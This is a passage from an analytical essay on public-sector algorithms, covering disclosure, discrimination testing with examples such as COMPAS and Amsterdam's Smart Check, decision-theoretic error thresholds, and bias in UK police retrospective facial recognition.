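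### Faults that remain after publication

Some systems would remain unlawful even if they were fully and honestly disclosed. Suppose a statute gives an official the power to decide claims, but a department uses a system that refuses them with no official involved. If the department publishes an accurate account of the system, claimants gain evidence that it is acting without legal power.

A published method can also be wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's yearly income, a method that is easy to explain, but it still produced false debts.

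The harder case is a published rule that a claimant cannot contest. The woman with 55 points might have a new address and bank account because she has left a violent partner. She knows the rule, and the department has applied it correctly to accurate data, so a better explanation of the score would not help her. She needs someone who will listen to her reason and has the power to act on it, or a rule that already allows for her situation.

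Disclosure can also shift work onto the people a system has harmed. The human rights lawyer Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, doubts that information about a complex system will always produce a meaningful explanation, even with expert help. He also warns that individuals may have to recognise a fault, prove it and persuade officials to act. This is difficult for someone who is waiting for money to buy food.

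### The reply that other challenges depend on disclosure

Supporters of disclosure can accept all these points. They need only claim that nobody outside government can find or prove a fault without publication, even if publication does not fix it. A lawyer has to know what a department's system does before arguing that the department lacks the power to do it, and a statistician cannot test a model for discrimination without knowing that it exists.

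SyRI offers a good illustration. During the case, the government revealed that the model gave more points to a sign of fraud if that sign was less common. This small disclosure is enough to raise a serious question, because a rare fact is not necessarily a suspicious one. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on the ratio

P(sign | fraud) ÷ P(sign | no fraud)

which compares how often the sign appears among people who commit fraud and among people who do not. A sign found in one in 1,000 people in both groups has a ratio of 1, so it is worthless as evidence however rare it is. A sign found in 20% of the first group and 2% of the second has a ratio of 10. A model that scored signs by rarity alone would give more points to the worthless one. SyRI's scores also depended on other things, so its designers may have avoided this mistake, but an outsider would have needed the indicators and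 the test results to find out.

The reply is right about most challenges, but not all. The claimants won the case against SyRI without seeing the model, because the judges counted its secrecy against the state. Courts can therefore protect people to some extent even when a government discloses very little.

The value of disclosure also depends on who can use the information. Civil society groups won the Dutch case with a trade union's support, but the court ruled that the claims of the two individuals who had joined them were inadmissible. Judgment came almost two years after the groups sued and six years after SyRI's legal basis took effect. Disclosure in time for such a lawsuit may help future claimants, but it comes too late for someone who needs an answer within a week.

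The main argument against disclosure is that it helps people cheat. This is a reasonable concern about the indicators in a model like SyRI, since a person who knows which records the state compares can make them agree. It is a much weaker reason for withholding an overall error rate. Knowing that three-quarters of a system's flags are wrong doesn't help a fraudster avoid being flagged, but it is important to a judge, a legislator or the official handling the flag.

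## What discrimination testing measures and what it misses

An overall error rate does not show who bears the errors. If three-quarters of a system's flags are wrong, the mistakes may fall evenly on all claimants or mostly on one nationality. To find out, testers compare the system's results across groups defined by sex, age, nationality or another characteristic.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

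EU and British law distinguish two kinds of discrimination, neither of which requires a bad motive. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts people with such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

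Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, give the example of a police force that accepted only recruits at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule did not mention sex, but it excluded far more women than men, so the EU's Court of Justice treated it as indirect discrimination. A police force can try to justify such a rule, a defence seldom available to a public body that discriminates directly.

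Learned models make this distinction harder to draw. A model can disadvantage an ethnic group without receiving anyone's ethnicity, because other facts, such as a person's previous addresses, may correlate with ethnicity. The Court of Justice counts the use of a proxy as direct discrimination if the proxy is "inseparably linked" to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex. It did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin.

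Even an explicit input can be hard to classify as direct or indirect discrimination. The Dutch tax authority used citizenship as a risk factor in its model for childcare benefits, part of a scandal over false fraud accusations that brought down the government in 2021. The Dutch data protection regulator analysed this as indirect discrimination, reasoning that the authority could have used a less harmful factor, such as one that treated citizens and lawful residents alike.

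Statistical tests matter most for indirect discrimination, because it concerns the effects of a rule. American lawyers call such effects "disparate impact". The US Constitution forbids only intentional discrimination, but federal regulations long barred bodies that receive federal money from using methods with a discriminatory effect. The Justice Department repealed its version of these regulations in December 2025. It argued in *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (Federal Register, 2025) that the underlying statute covers only intentional discrimination, and that fear of liability pushes organisations to make decisions by race. The education and health departments made similar changes the next year, according to *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (ABC News, 2026) and *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (KFF,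 2026). The same test result may therefore be useful evidence in a European court but have much less legal force against an American state agency.

### Why the main tests conflict

One common test compares flag rates, the share of each group that the system flags. Another compares false positive rates, the share of people with nothing wrong whom the system flags. A third compares precision, or how often a flag is correct. The false positive rate matters most to honest claimants because it is their chance of being wrongly flagged, while precision matters more to an investigator opening a flagged file.

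These measures conflicted in a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true, because a tool with equal precision must have unequal error rates when one group reoffends more often than the other.

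Suppose a benefits office uses the same model for two groups of 10,000 claimants each. In both groups, the model flags half of the incorrect claims, and 40% of the claims it flags are actually incorrect.

In the first group, 400 claims (4%) are incorrect, and the model flags 200 of them. Those 200 are 40% of its flags, so it also flagged 300 correct claims. The group has 9,600 correct claims, so the false positive rate is 300 ÷ 9,600, or about 3.1%.

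In the second group, only 1% of claims, or 100, are incorrect. The model catches 50 of them and wrongly flags 75 of the 9,900 correct claims, a false positive rate of about 0.76%.

The general formula, which Chouldechova derived, is

FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

where FPR is the false positive rate, *p* is the base rate, PPV is the precision and TPR is the share of true cases that the system catches. In the example, precision and the share caught are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from the base rate. An honest claimant in the first group is about four times as likely to face a wrongful flag as one in the second. The flag rates also differ, at 5% and 1.25%.

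To close the gap, the office could flag more honest people in the second group until the false positive rate there also reached 3.1%, but precision in that group would fall from 40% to about 14%. Or it could keep precision at 40% and lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.76%, but it would then catch only about 12% of that group's incorrect claims instead of half. Precision, the false positive rate and the share of incorrect claims caught can all match across the groups only if the groups have the same base rate or the model never flags an honest person.

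In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the tool had been equally precise for both groups and had flagged the same share of reoffenders in each, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

The formula takes the base rate as given, but somebody has to measure it. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, they will record more crime there, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) explains in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*. A model trained on those records will give the neighbourhood's residents higher scores, and those scores will look precise when tested against the same records.

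### Why the law does not choose one test

Each test depends on a view of what should be equal. A government that requires equal flag rates treats any recorded difference between groups as irrelevant, perhaps because it distrusts the records or thinks past injustice caused the difference. One that requires equal false positive rates accepts the recorded outcomes and allows flag rates to differ because of them. Equal precision means a flag is equally reliable for each group, but it does not limit how many honest people in any one group are investigated.

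A court asks whether a rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, whether there is a good enough reason for the rule, and whether a less harmful alternative would do. Weerts and colleagues find that the Court of Justice rarely relies on statistics to answer these questions and has set no fixed threshold. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim compensation for dismissal. The court thought this gap did not, on its face, show that a considerably smaller share of women qualified, but it did not say how large a gap would have been enough. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) concludes that no statistical measure yet reliably captures the European idea of discrimination, because that idea depends on context.

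A public body can also satisfy a test in ways that the law may not allow. The benefits office in the example could equalise its false positive rates by wrongly flagging more people in the second group, which would help nobody. The Court of Justice usually requires instead that the disadvantaged group get the better treatment that the other group already has. Setting a different threshold for each group is also risky. Weerts and colleagues compare it to a quota, and the court has accepted only flexible quotas.

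Because of this flexibility, a department cannot be sure in advance that its system complies, and it may report only the test that its system passes. The equality duty from *Bridges* also does not specify which figures British departments should compare. A department could reduce the problem by publishing several measures and explaining its choice between them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a welfare model meant to avoid the faults of earlier Dutch systems. It would pick out applications that needed investigation, a job then done by caseworkers. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and they found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it investigated, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes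 Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The city's team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, but not sex, nationality or age. It was of a type designed to be easy to explain, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56. One official then checked the flag, another investigated the application and a third made the final decision, as the city explained in Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*.

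Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in the training data. Staff had used their own judgement to decide which past cases had been worth investigating, so the model could learn their prejudices. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

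Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, wrote its own tests, and the city ran them on confidential records and returned the totals. The results for the first version of the model show how much depends on the choice of measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
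| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on precision, because its flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of the whole group wrongly flagged, because it had the humane aim of spreading the burden of needless investigations evenly. But this measure understates the risk to honest people in a group with many incorrect applications, because it divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the size of the whole group, including people whose applications were incorrect and who therefore could not be wrongly flagged. On the city's measure, the rate for non-Dutch applicants was about 1.3 times the rate for Dutch applicants, while their false positive rate was 1.7 times as high.

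Applicants of non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those of Western nationality to be wrongly flagged, an even wider gap. The team responded by reweighting the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants whose cases had been worth investigating and non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to all others. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion that the model could learn.

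The reweighting nearly closed the gap the city had chosen to measure. In internal tests, the model also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, and so did a bias against full-time parents, which the city had not looked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a correction for migrants as a whole might still leave migrant women worse off.

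In mid-2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences for the applicants. The model was again biased, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The city investigated more people than before, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that warranted investigation.

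Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversed bias. Chance may explain some of the reversal in a pilot of this size, and the new applicants may have differed from the people in the training data.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a model that showed such bias. Project staff had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

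Amsterdam then went back to caseworkers, although it had found in its own tests that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that this decision had bias in it too. The objection is fair, since a city can find out whether a model improves on its officials only by testing both. Amsterdam did test both, which is rare, but it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process.

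The pilot is good evidence that one successful test before launch is not enough. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts makes the general point that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still presents the favourable results from before the pilot, so anyone who relied on it would be misled about how the system performed.

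Most governments have done less to test for discrimination. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, reports that independent evaluations of government systems in use remain scarce.

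### When every group has the same error rate

In March 2022, two months before the first bias results, Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, asked the city to abandon Smart Check. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That objection would have been just as strong if the model's error rate had been the same for every group.

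*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) turns this kind of objection into a general argument. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be using it to help decide whom to jail before trial, and so locking people up for crimes they had not committed and might never commit. Critics of this practice say that the state should treat people as responsible agents who can choose to obey the law. Narayanan argues only that an equality test cannot settle this debate, and does not try to settle it himself.

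Looking for justice in an algorithm's statistics is a "category error", because justice belongs to the whole system of institutions, officials and rules around the algorithm. Kentucky offers some evidence for this. When judges there began using risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, even though both groups saw similar increases in release within any one county. Testing the scores alone could not have revealed this disparity, which arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas.

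A system can also be equally unfair to every group. Suppose a department froze the payments of one in five claimants, chosen by lottery. Flag rates and false positive rates would be the same for men and women and for every nationality, apart from chance, so the system would pass two of the three main tests while detecting nothing. Narayanan sees a similar problem in hiring software. Vendors advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let outsiders check whether the products predict job performance. Journalists testing one video-interview tool found that it gave the same candidate a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

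Discrimination tests leave out some groups because the law does not protect them. EU equality directives do not cover income, so a model that singles out poor people may be lawful under them unless it also disadvantages a protected group. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that a machine-learning model can sort people into new categories that match no protected characteristic, and that this may still be unfair. O'Sullivan (2026) argues in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that flagging poor families of all races at the same rate does not help if mass surveillance of the poor is itself wrong.

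Researchers can study some of these wider questions with numbers. Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and serving jail terms of various lengths. The answers implied that even a short time in jail does grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detaining them. Other methods might produce a different answer, but such a survey addresses whether detention is just much more directly than a comparison of error rates does.

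### Why equality testing is still worth having

Defenders of equality testing can accept most of this and still regard such testing as the best-developed check. Its measures have exact definitions, outsiders can repeat the calculations, and discrimination law gives people a way to act on the results. For example, once a claimant has produced enough evidence to suggest discrimination, EU law requires the other side to disprove it. There is no comparable procedure for establishing that a welfare policy subjects poor people to too much suspicion.

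The tests have also changed what organisations do. Narayanan accepts that companies and governments have generally been willing to fix plainly discriminatory algorithms, and credits campaigners for this. British police, for instance, changed a tool for assessing suspects after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. In an even better example, Amsterdam stopped Smart Check in 2023 because of the figures on bias, after continuing with it in 2022 despite the Participation Council's broad objection.

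On this view, voters and legislatures should decide whether a state may detain people based on a prediction. A judge who banned the practice only because it was unjust, without finding that it broke any law, would take that decision away from them. Narayanan similarly says that scholars can define fairness in dozens of ways, but a society should decide through democratic politics how much inequality it will accept.

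This reply holds only if politicians get a real chance to decide. Amsterdam's councillors learned about the Smart Check pilot only in the month it was due to begin, after years of development. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt the city was informing the council rather than asking it to vote. If officials present a system as a technical project that has passed its bias tests, politicians may never debate whether to build it.

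Some of the wider objections are legal as well as political, since public law may already entitle a person to a fair hearing and a decision based on evidence. Narayanan observes that campaigners have found it much harder to win explanations and appeals than to get statistical disparities fixed. One reason is that explanations and appeals need staff, and governments often adopt algorithms to reduce staffing.

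## How an error threshold distributes mistakes

Every group's error rate depends on the threshold. If a department lowers the threshold, its system finds more people who were overpaid, but also wrongly flags more who were not. Testers usually look for discrimination at a threshold the department has already chosen. The department may leave that threshold out of its public record, as DWP did for Universal Credit advances. Neither disclosure nor an equality test can determine where the threshold should be.

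### A formula for the threshold

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, gives a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that a claimant has been overpaid, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative.

If the department flags the claimant, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost (the average over many similar claimants) is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it leaves the claimant alone, its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

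(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN). The department should therefore flag the claimant when

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing an overpayment is four times as bad as flagging an honest person, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the threshold for convicting someone is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%.

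The formula works only if the score is a real probability, and many scores are not. Amsterdam's Smart Check was trained on data in which suspicious applications were far more common than in practice, so a score at its threshold of 0.56 probably meant much less than a 56% chance that something was wrong with the application.

### Why the costs are value judgments

Suppose a department spends £40 of staff time on each false flag and is £400 worse off when it misses an overpayment than when it finds one. If it counts only its own costs, the threshold is 40 ÷ 440, or about 9%. If it also counts the harm to an honest claimant whose payment arrives late, and values that harm at £200, a false flag costs £240 and the threshold rises to 240 ÷ 640, or 37.5%.

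The model and the data are the same in both cases, but the threshold quadruples because the department has decided to count the claimant's hardship. The £200 is a judgement that cannot be looked up in any accounts. A week's delay may barely matter to someone with savings, but may leave someone without savings unable to buy food. The department also has to decide whether a pound lost by the taxpayer matters as much as a pound lost by a person on a low income.

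Some people would object to putting a price on such harm, and might say that the state must not treat an innocent person as a suspect merely because doing so saves money overall. A legislature could respect that view by capping the share of honest people whom a system may flag, whatever the savings, but someone would still have to choose the cap. A department that uses real probabilities and sets its threshold at *t* acts as if a missed case were (1 − *t*) ÷ *t* times as bad as a false flag. At a threshold of 5%, that is 19 times as bad, even if nobody in the department has discussed the question.

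### One model with two thresholds

In this invented example, a benefits office uses a model to check 100,000 claimants, of whom 2,000 have been overpaid. The office can choose between two thresholds.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged correctly | 1,600 | 900 |
| Flagged wrongly | 8,400 | 1,100 |
| Overpaid people missed | 400 | 1,100 |
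| Precision | 16% | 45% |

With the low threshold, the office finds 700 more overpaid people and wrongly flags 7,300 more honest ones. That is about 10.4 extra false flags for each extra overpayment found, so the low threshold is better only if missing an overpayment does more than about 10.4 times as much harm as a false flag. If a false flag does £50 of harm, a missed overpayment would have to do more than about £520 of harm.

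The low threshold's precision of 16% makes the extra flags look more useful than they are, because it is an average over all 10,000 people flagged, including the 2,000 whom the office would have flagged anyway. Of the 8,000 people flagged only at the low threshold, 700 (less than 9%) were overpaid. An office that wants to justify lowering its threshold should therefore publish the results for the additional people it would flag.

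### Cautious and dangerous errors in Durham

Durham police designed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which they developed with researchers at the University of Cambridge, to favour one kind of mistake over another. HART helped custody officers decide which suspects could join Checkpoint, a programme that let people avoid prosecution if they kept to an agreement addressing the causes of their offending. The tool used 34 facts about a suspect to predict whether they would offend in the next two years. It rated suspects as high risk if it predicted a serious offence, moderate risk if it predicted a less serious one, and low risk if it predicted none. Only those rated moderate risk were eligible for Checkpoint.

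Marion Oswald and colleagues, two of whom had worked on HART, describe its design in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018). They call it a "dangerous error" when someone rated as a lower risk goes on to commit a serious offence, and a "cautious error" when someone rated as high risk does not. The designers treated dangerous errors as worse, so they accepted a larger number of cautious errors.

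HART was a random forest, a model made of many decision trees that each vote on the result. Designers can make such a model more cautious by training each tree on more examples of serious offenders, so that more trees vote "high risk" in doubtful cases. This has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for a high-risk rating.

The designers had a good reason for their choice, because a serious offence can destroy a victim's life. But a suspect wrongly rated as high risk could lose the chance to avoid prosecution, and the designers had knowingly made that mistake more common. An officer who saw only the words "high risk" would also need to know about the weighting, because the rating includes people who would probably not commit a serious offence. Durham's openness about the weighting at least allowed outsiders to dispute it. The public learned about a similar choice in a much larger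 police system more than a year after police chiefs had made it.

### Face searches on the Police National Database

The Police National Database lets British forces share intelligence. It includes about 19 million custody photographs, which police take when they detain someone at a station. Officers with an image of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, can search these photographs for the same face. Police call this retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish it from live systems that scan people as they walk past. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the algorithm.

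The algorithm scores how similar each stored face is to the face in the image and returns the closest candidates that score above a threshold. A similarity score of 0.8 does not mean there is an 80% chance that the two photographs show the same person.

The Home Office commissioned the tests from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, which reported them in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, and about 180,000 real custody images. It ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the collection. It then ran 3,914 searches for people whose photograph was not there, so any candidate the algorithm returned was a false match.

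With no threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even when the person is not in the collection. The laboratory therefore tested five thresholds:

| Threshold | Right person returned | False match, all searches | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
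| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

The last five columns show how often a search falsely matched someone who was not in the collection. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for white people. It was also higher for people under 42 than for older people.

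Each step down the table adds more false matches than the one before. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, half of them for people who are in the database. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 would find the right person in about 28 more searches and return a false match in one more. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 would find the right person in one or two more searches and return a false match in about 98 more.

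The size of the racial disparity depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.70, searches for Black women were about five times as likely to return a false match as searches for white women, and at 0.80 they were nearly 100 times as likely. But the gap between the two rates shrank from 57 percentage points to 10, because false matches became much rarer for everyone. Quoting only the ratio could therefore make the stricter threshold look worse, although it protects more people in every group.

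At the strictest setting, 0.90, there were no false matches, but the groups differed in how often the algorithm missed a match. It found 98% of the Asian people it should have found, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. When police miss a match, an offender may benefit and the victim's case may never be solved. At 0.85, false matches were so rare that the laboratory could not establish a statistically significant difference between groups, and the algorithm still found 97% of the people it should have found.

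A false match harms someone whose old custody photograph looks like the unknown person in the CCTV image and who may now become a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who these people would be if police searched for the same mix of people as they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top false matches, although they were about 1% of those arrested. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of those arrested. If police instead searched for equal numbers from each group, Black women's share of the top false matches would rise to 37%. The laboratory concluded that who the police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

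These tests probably understate the errors in real searches. The volunteers' photographs were generally sharp, while CCTV images are often blurred. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test collection, so it contains many more strangers who could be mistaken for the person in the image. If every stored photograph had the same small and independent chance of a false match, a rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 19% in the full database. This estimate is rough because the database contains several photographs of some people, and the chances of a false match for those photographs are not independent.

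### The higher threshold and its reversal

According to Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned about the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates Britain's forces, responded by ordering a higher threshold. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

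According to the council's documents, the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit".

The figures for that fall do not show how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory, the strictest setting lost only about 8% of the right people. If real images had produced similar results, most of the lost matches would have been false. But blurred images produce lower scores, so the police probably lost many correct matches too. Forces could have found out by checking a sample of the lost matches to see how many had led to the right person.

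The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the system now uses, but the Home Office summary contains a clue. It states that the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's tests, the algorithm reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the collection returned a false match. In the summary, the Home Office acknowledges only that the algorithm is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

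The Home Office published the tests in December 2025, over a year after police chiefs learned of the bias. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of it only the week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. During that year, outsiders could not have challenged the threshold because the public did not know it had been raised and then lowered.

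Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny. The police can answer that solving crimes is a legitimate aim, not just a convenience, but under indirect discrimination law they would also have to show that no less harmful alternative would work. An intermediate threshold is one obvious such alternative, since 0.85 performed well in the laboratory.

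### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office first responded to the bias by buying a better algorithm, made by Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory ran the same searches with it and reported the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025).

In this test, the new algorithm scored every correct match above every false one. It uses a different scale, on which the highest score for a false match was 3,051 and the lowest score for a correct one was 3,981. At any threshold between those scores, it found everyone it should have and returned no false matches for any group, so the police would not have had to choose between catching suspects and protecting innocent people.

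Forces could face this choice again in practice, because some correct matches may score below 3,981 on poor images, and some false ones may score above 3,051 in a larger database. Forces that wanted more leads could then lower the threshold, as they did before. When the laboratory set the threshold low enough for 5% of searches to return a false match, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The difference between the six combinations of ethnicity and sex was not statistically significant, but with only 60 Black women among the volunteers, the test could easily miss a real difference. The Home Office's statement that the new algorithm has "no statistically significant bias" is therefore a weaker assurance than it sounds, and depends on the threshold.

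It is also unclear why police had to make such a harsh trade-off for so long. The database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says several upgrades since version 5.5 have improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The company has an interest in saying so, but the Home Office could have tested the claim before forces had to choose between bias and lost leads.

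The Home Office planned to begin operational tests of the Idemia algorithm in early 2026. In November 2026, police inspectors found that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

### The police case for the lower threshold

Police have solved crimes with face searches. A South Wales Police study found that officers could identify a suspect in minutes instead of about 14 days, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023). The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes a case in which a search identified an offender within ten minutes. After the riots of summer 2024, searches led to 127 arrests, according to the government document *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition*. Police also use face searches to identify missing or dead people, whose families may have no other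 way to learn what happened.

These examples show that searching is useful, but not that it needs the lower threshold, since some of the matches may have scored high enough to appear under the stricter one too.

A better argument for a low threshold is that a match is only a lead. The Home Office requires both a trained operator and the investigating officer to compare the faces, then look for other evidence before acting. If they do this well, a false match takes up some staff time and the innocent person never hears about it. If the algorithm misses a correct match, nobody gets the chance to fix the mistake, and a violent offender may remain free. On these assumptions, the formula supports a low threshold.

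It also shows how much depends on the checks. The cost of a false match is

C_FP = *k* + *q* × *H*

where *k* is the cost of checking it, *q* is the chance that the checkers wrongly accept it, and *H* is the harm to the innocent person if they do. Suppose that checking costs 1 unit, becoming a suspect costs an innocent person 500, and missing a correct match costs 100. If the checkers accept one false match in 100, a false match costs 6 on average, and police should pursue any match with more than about a 6% chance of being correct. If they accept one in ten, it costs 51 and the threshold rises to 34%.

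Nobody has published a figure for *q*. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, not the officers' checks. The Home Office nevertheless relied on those checks as its second answer to the bias. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that there was "human involvement in every step of the process". The police also reissued their training and guidance to remind officers of the checks. This could help, but it does not show that officers were following the guidance, and people who review a machine's suggestions may be prone to automation bias.

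Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, which is some reassurance, but that leaves out innocent people whom officers questioned without arresting. American cases show that the checks can fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. In one case, police arrested Christopher Gatlin because of a match to a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face, with no other evidence to support it.

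### How investigators used the matches

When it published the tests, the Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine how police were using the system. In 2025 the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing an investigation, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported.

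UK police inspectors published their findings on retrospective facial recognition (RFR) in November 2026, shortly after the government announced new laws on police facial recognition. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises them from the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", and some did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took "inappropriate investigative action".

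The inspectors also found that some users had searched with blurred images or images containing several faces, which made the results less reliable. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so the people in them could still appear as false matches.

These findings weaken the argument for the low threshold but do not refute it. They show that false matches can get past the checks, but the published accounts do not include a rate, and the worst cases were few. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said the police were committed to using it responsibly and welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of its "exciting possibilities". Kathryn Stone, the inspector responsible, said forces must be able to show that decisions "are still subject to human judgment". Her demand is fair because forces are relying on that judgement to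 justify a threshold that produces more false matches.

Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's article on the inspection, *Facial recognition technology* (2026). CaraComp sells face-comparison software. The figure from before the brief increase in the threshold was 56%, but the two figures may not count the same thing. Neither shows how many of the possible matches were correct.

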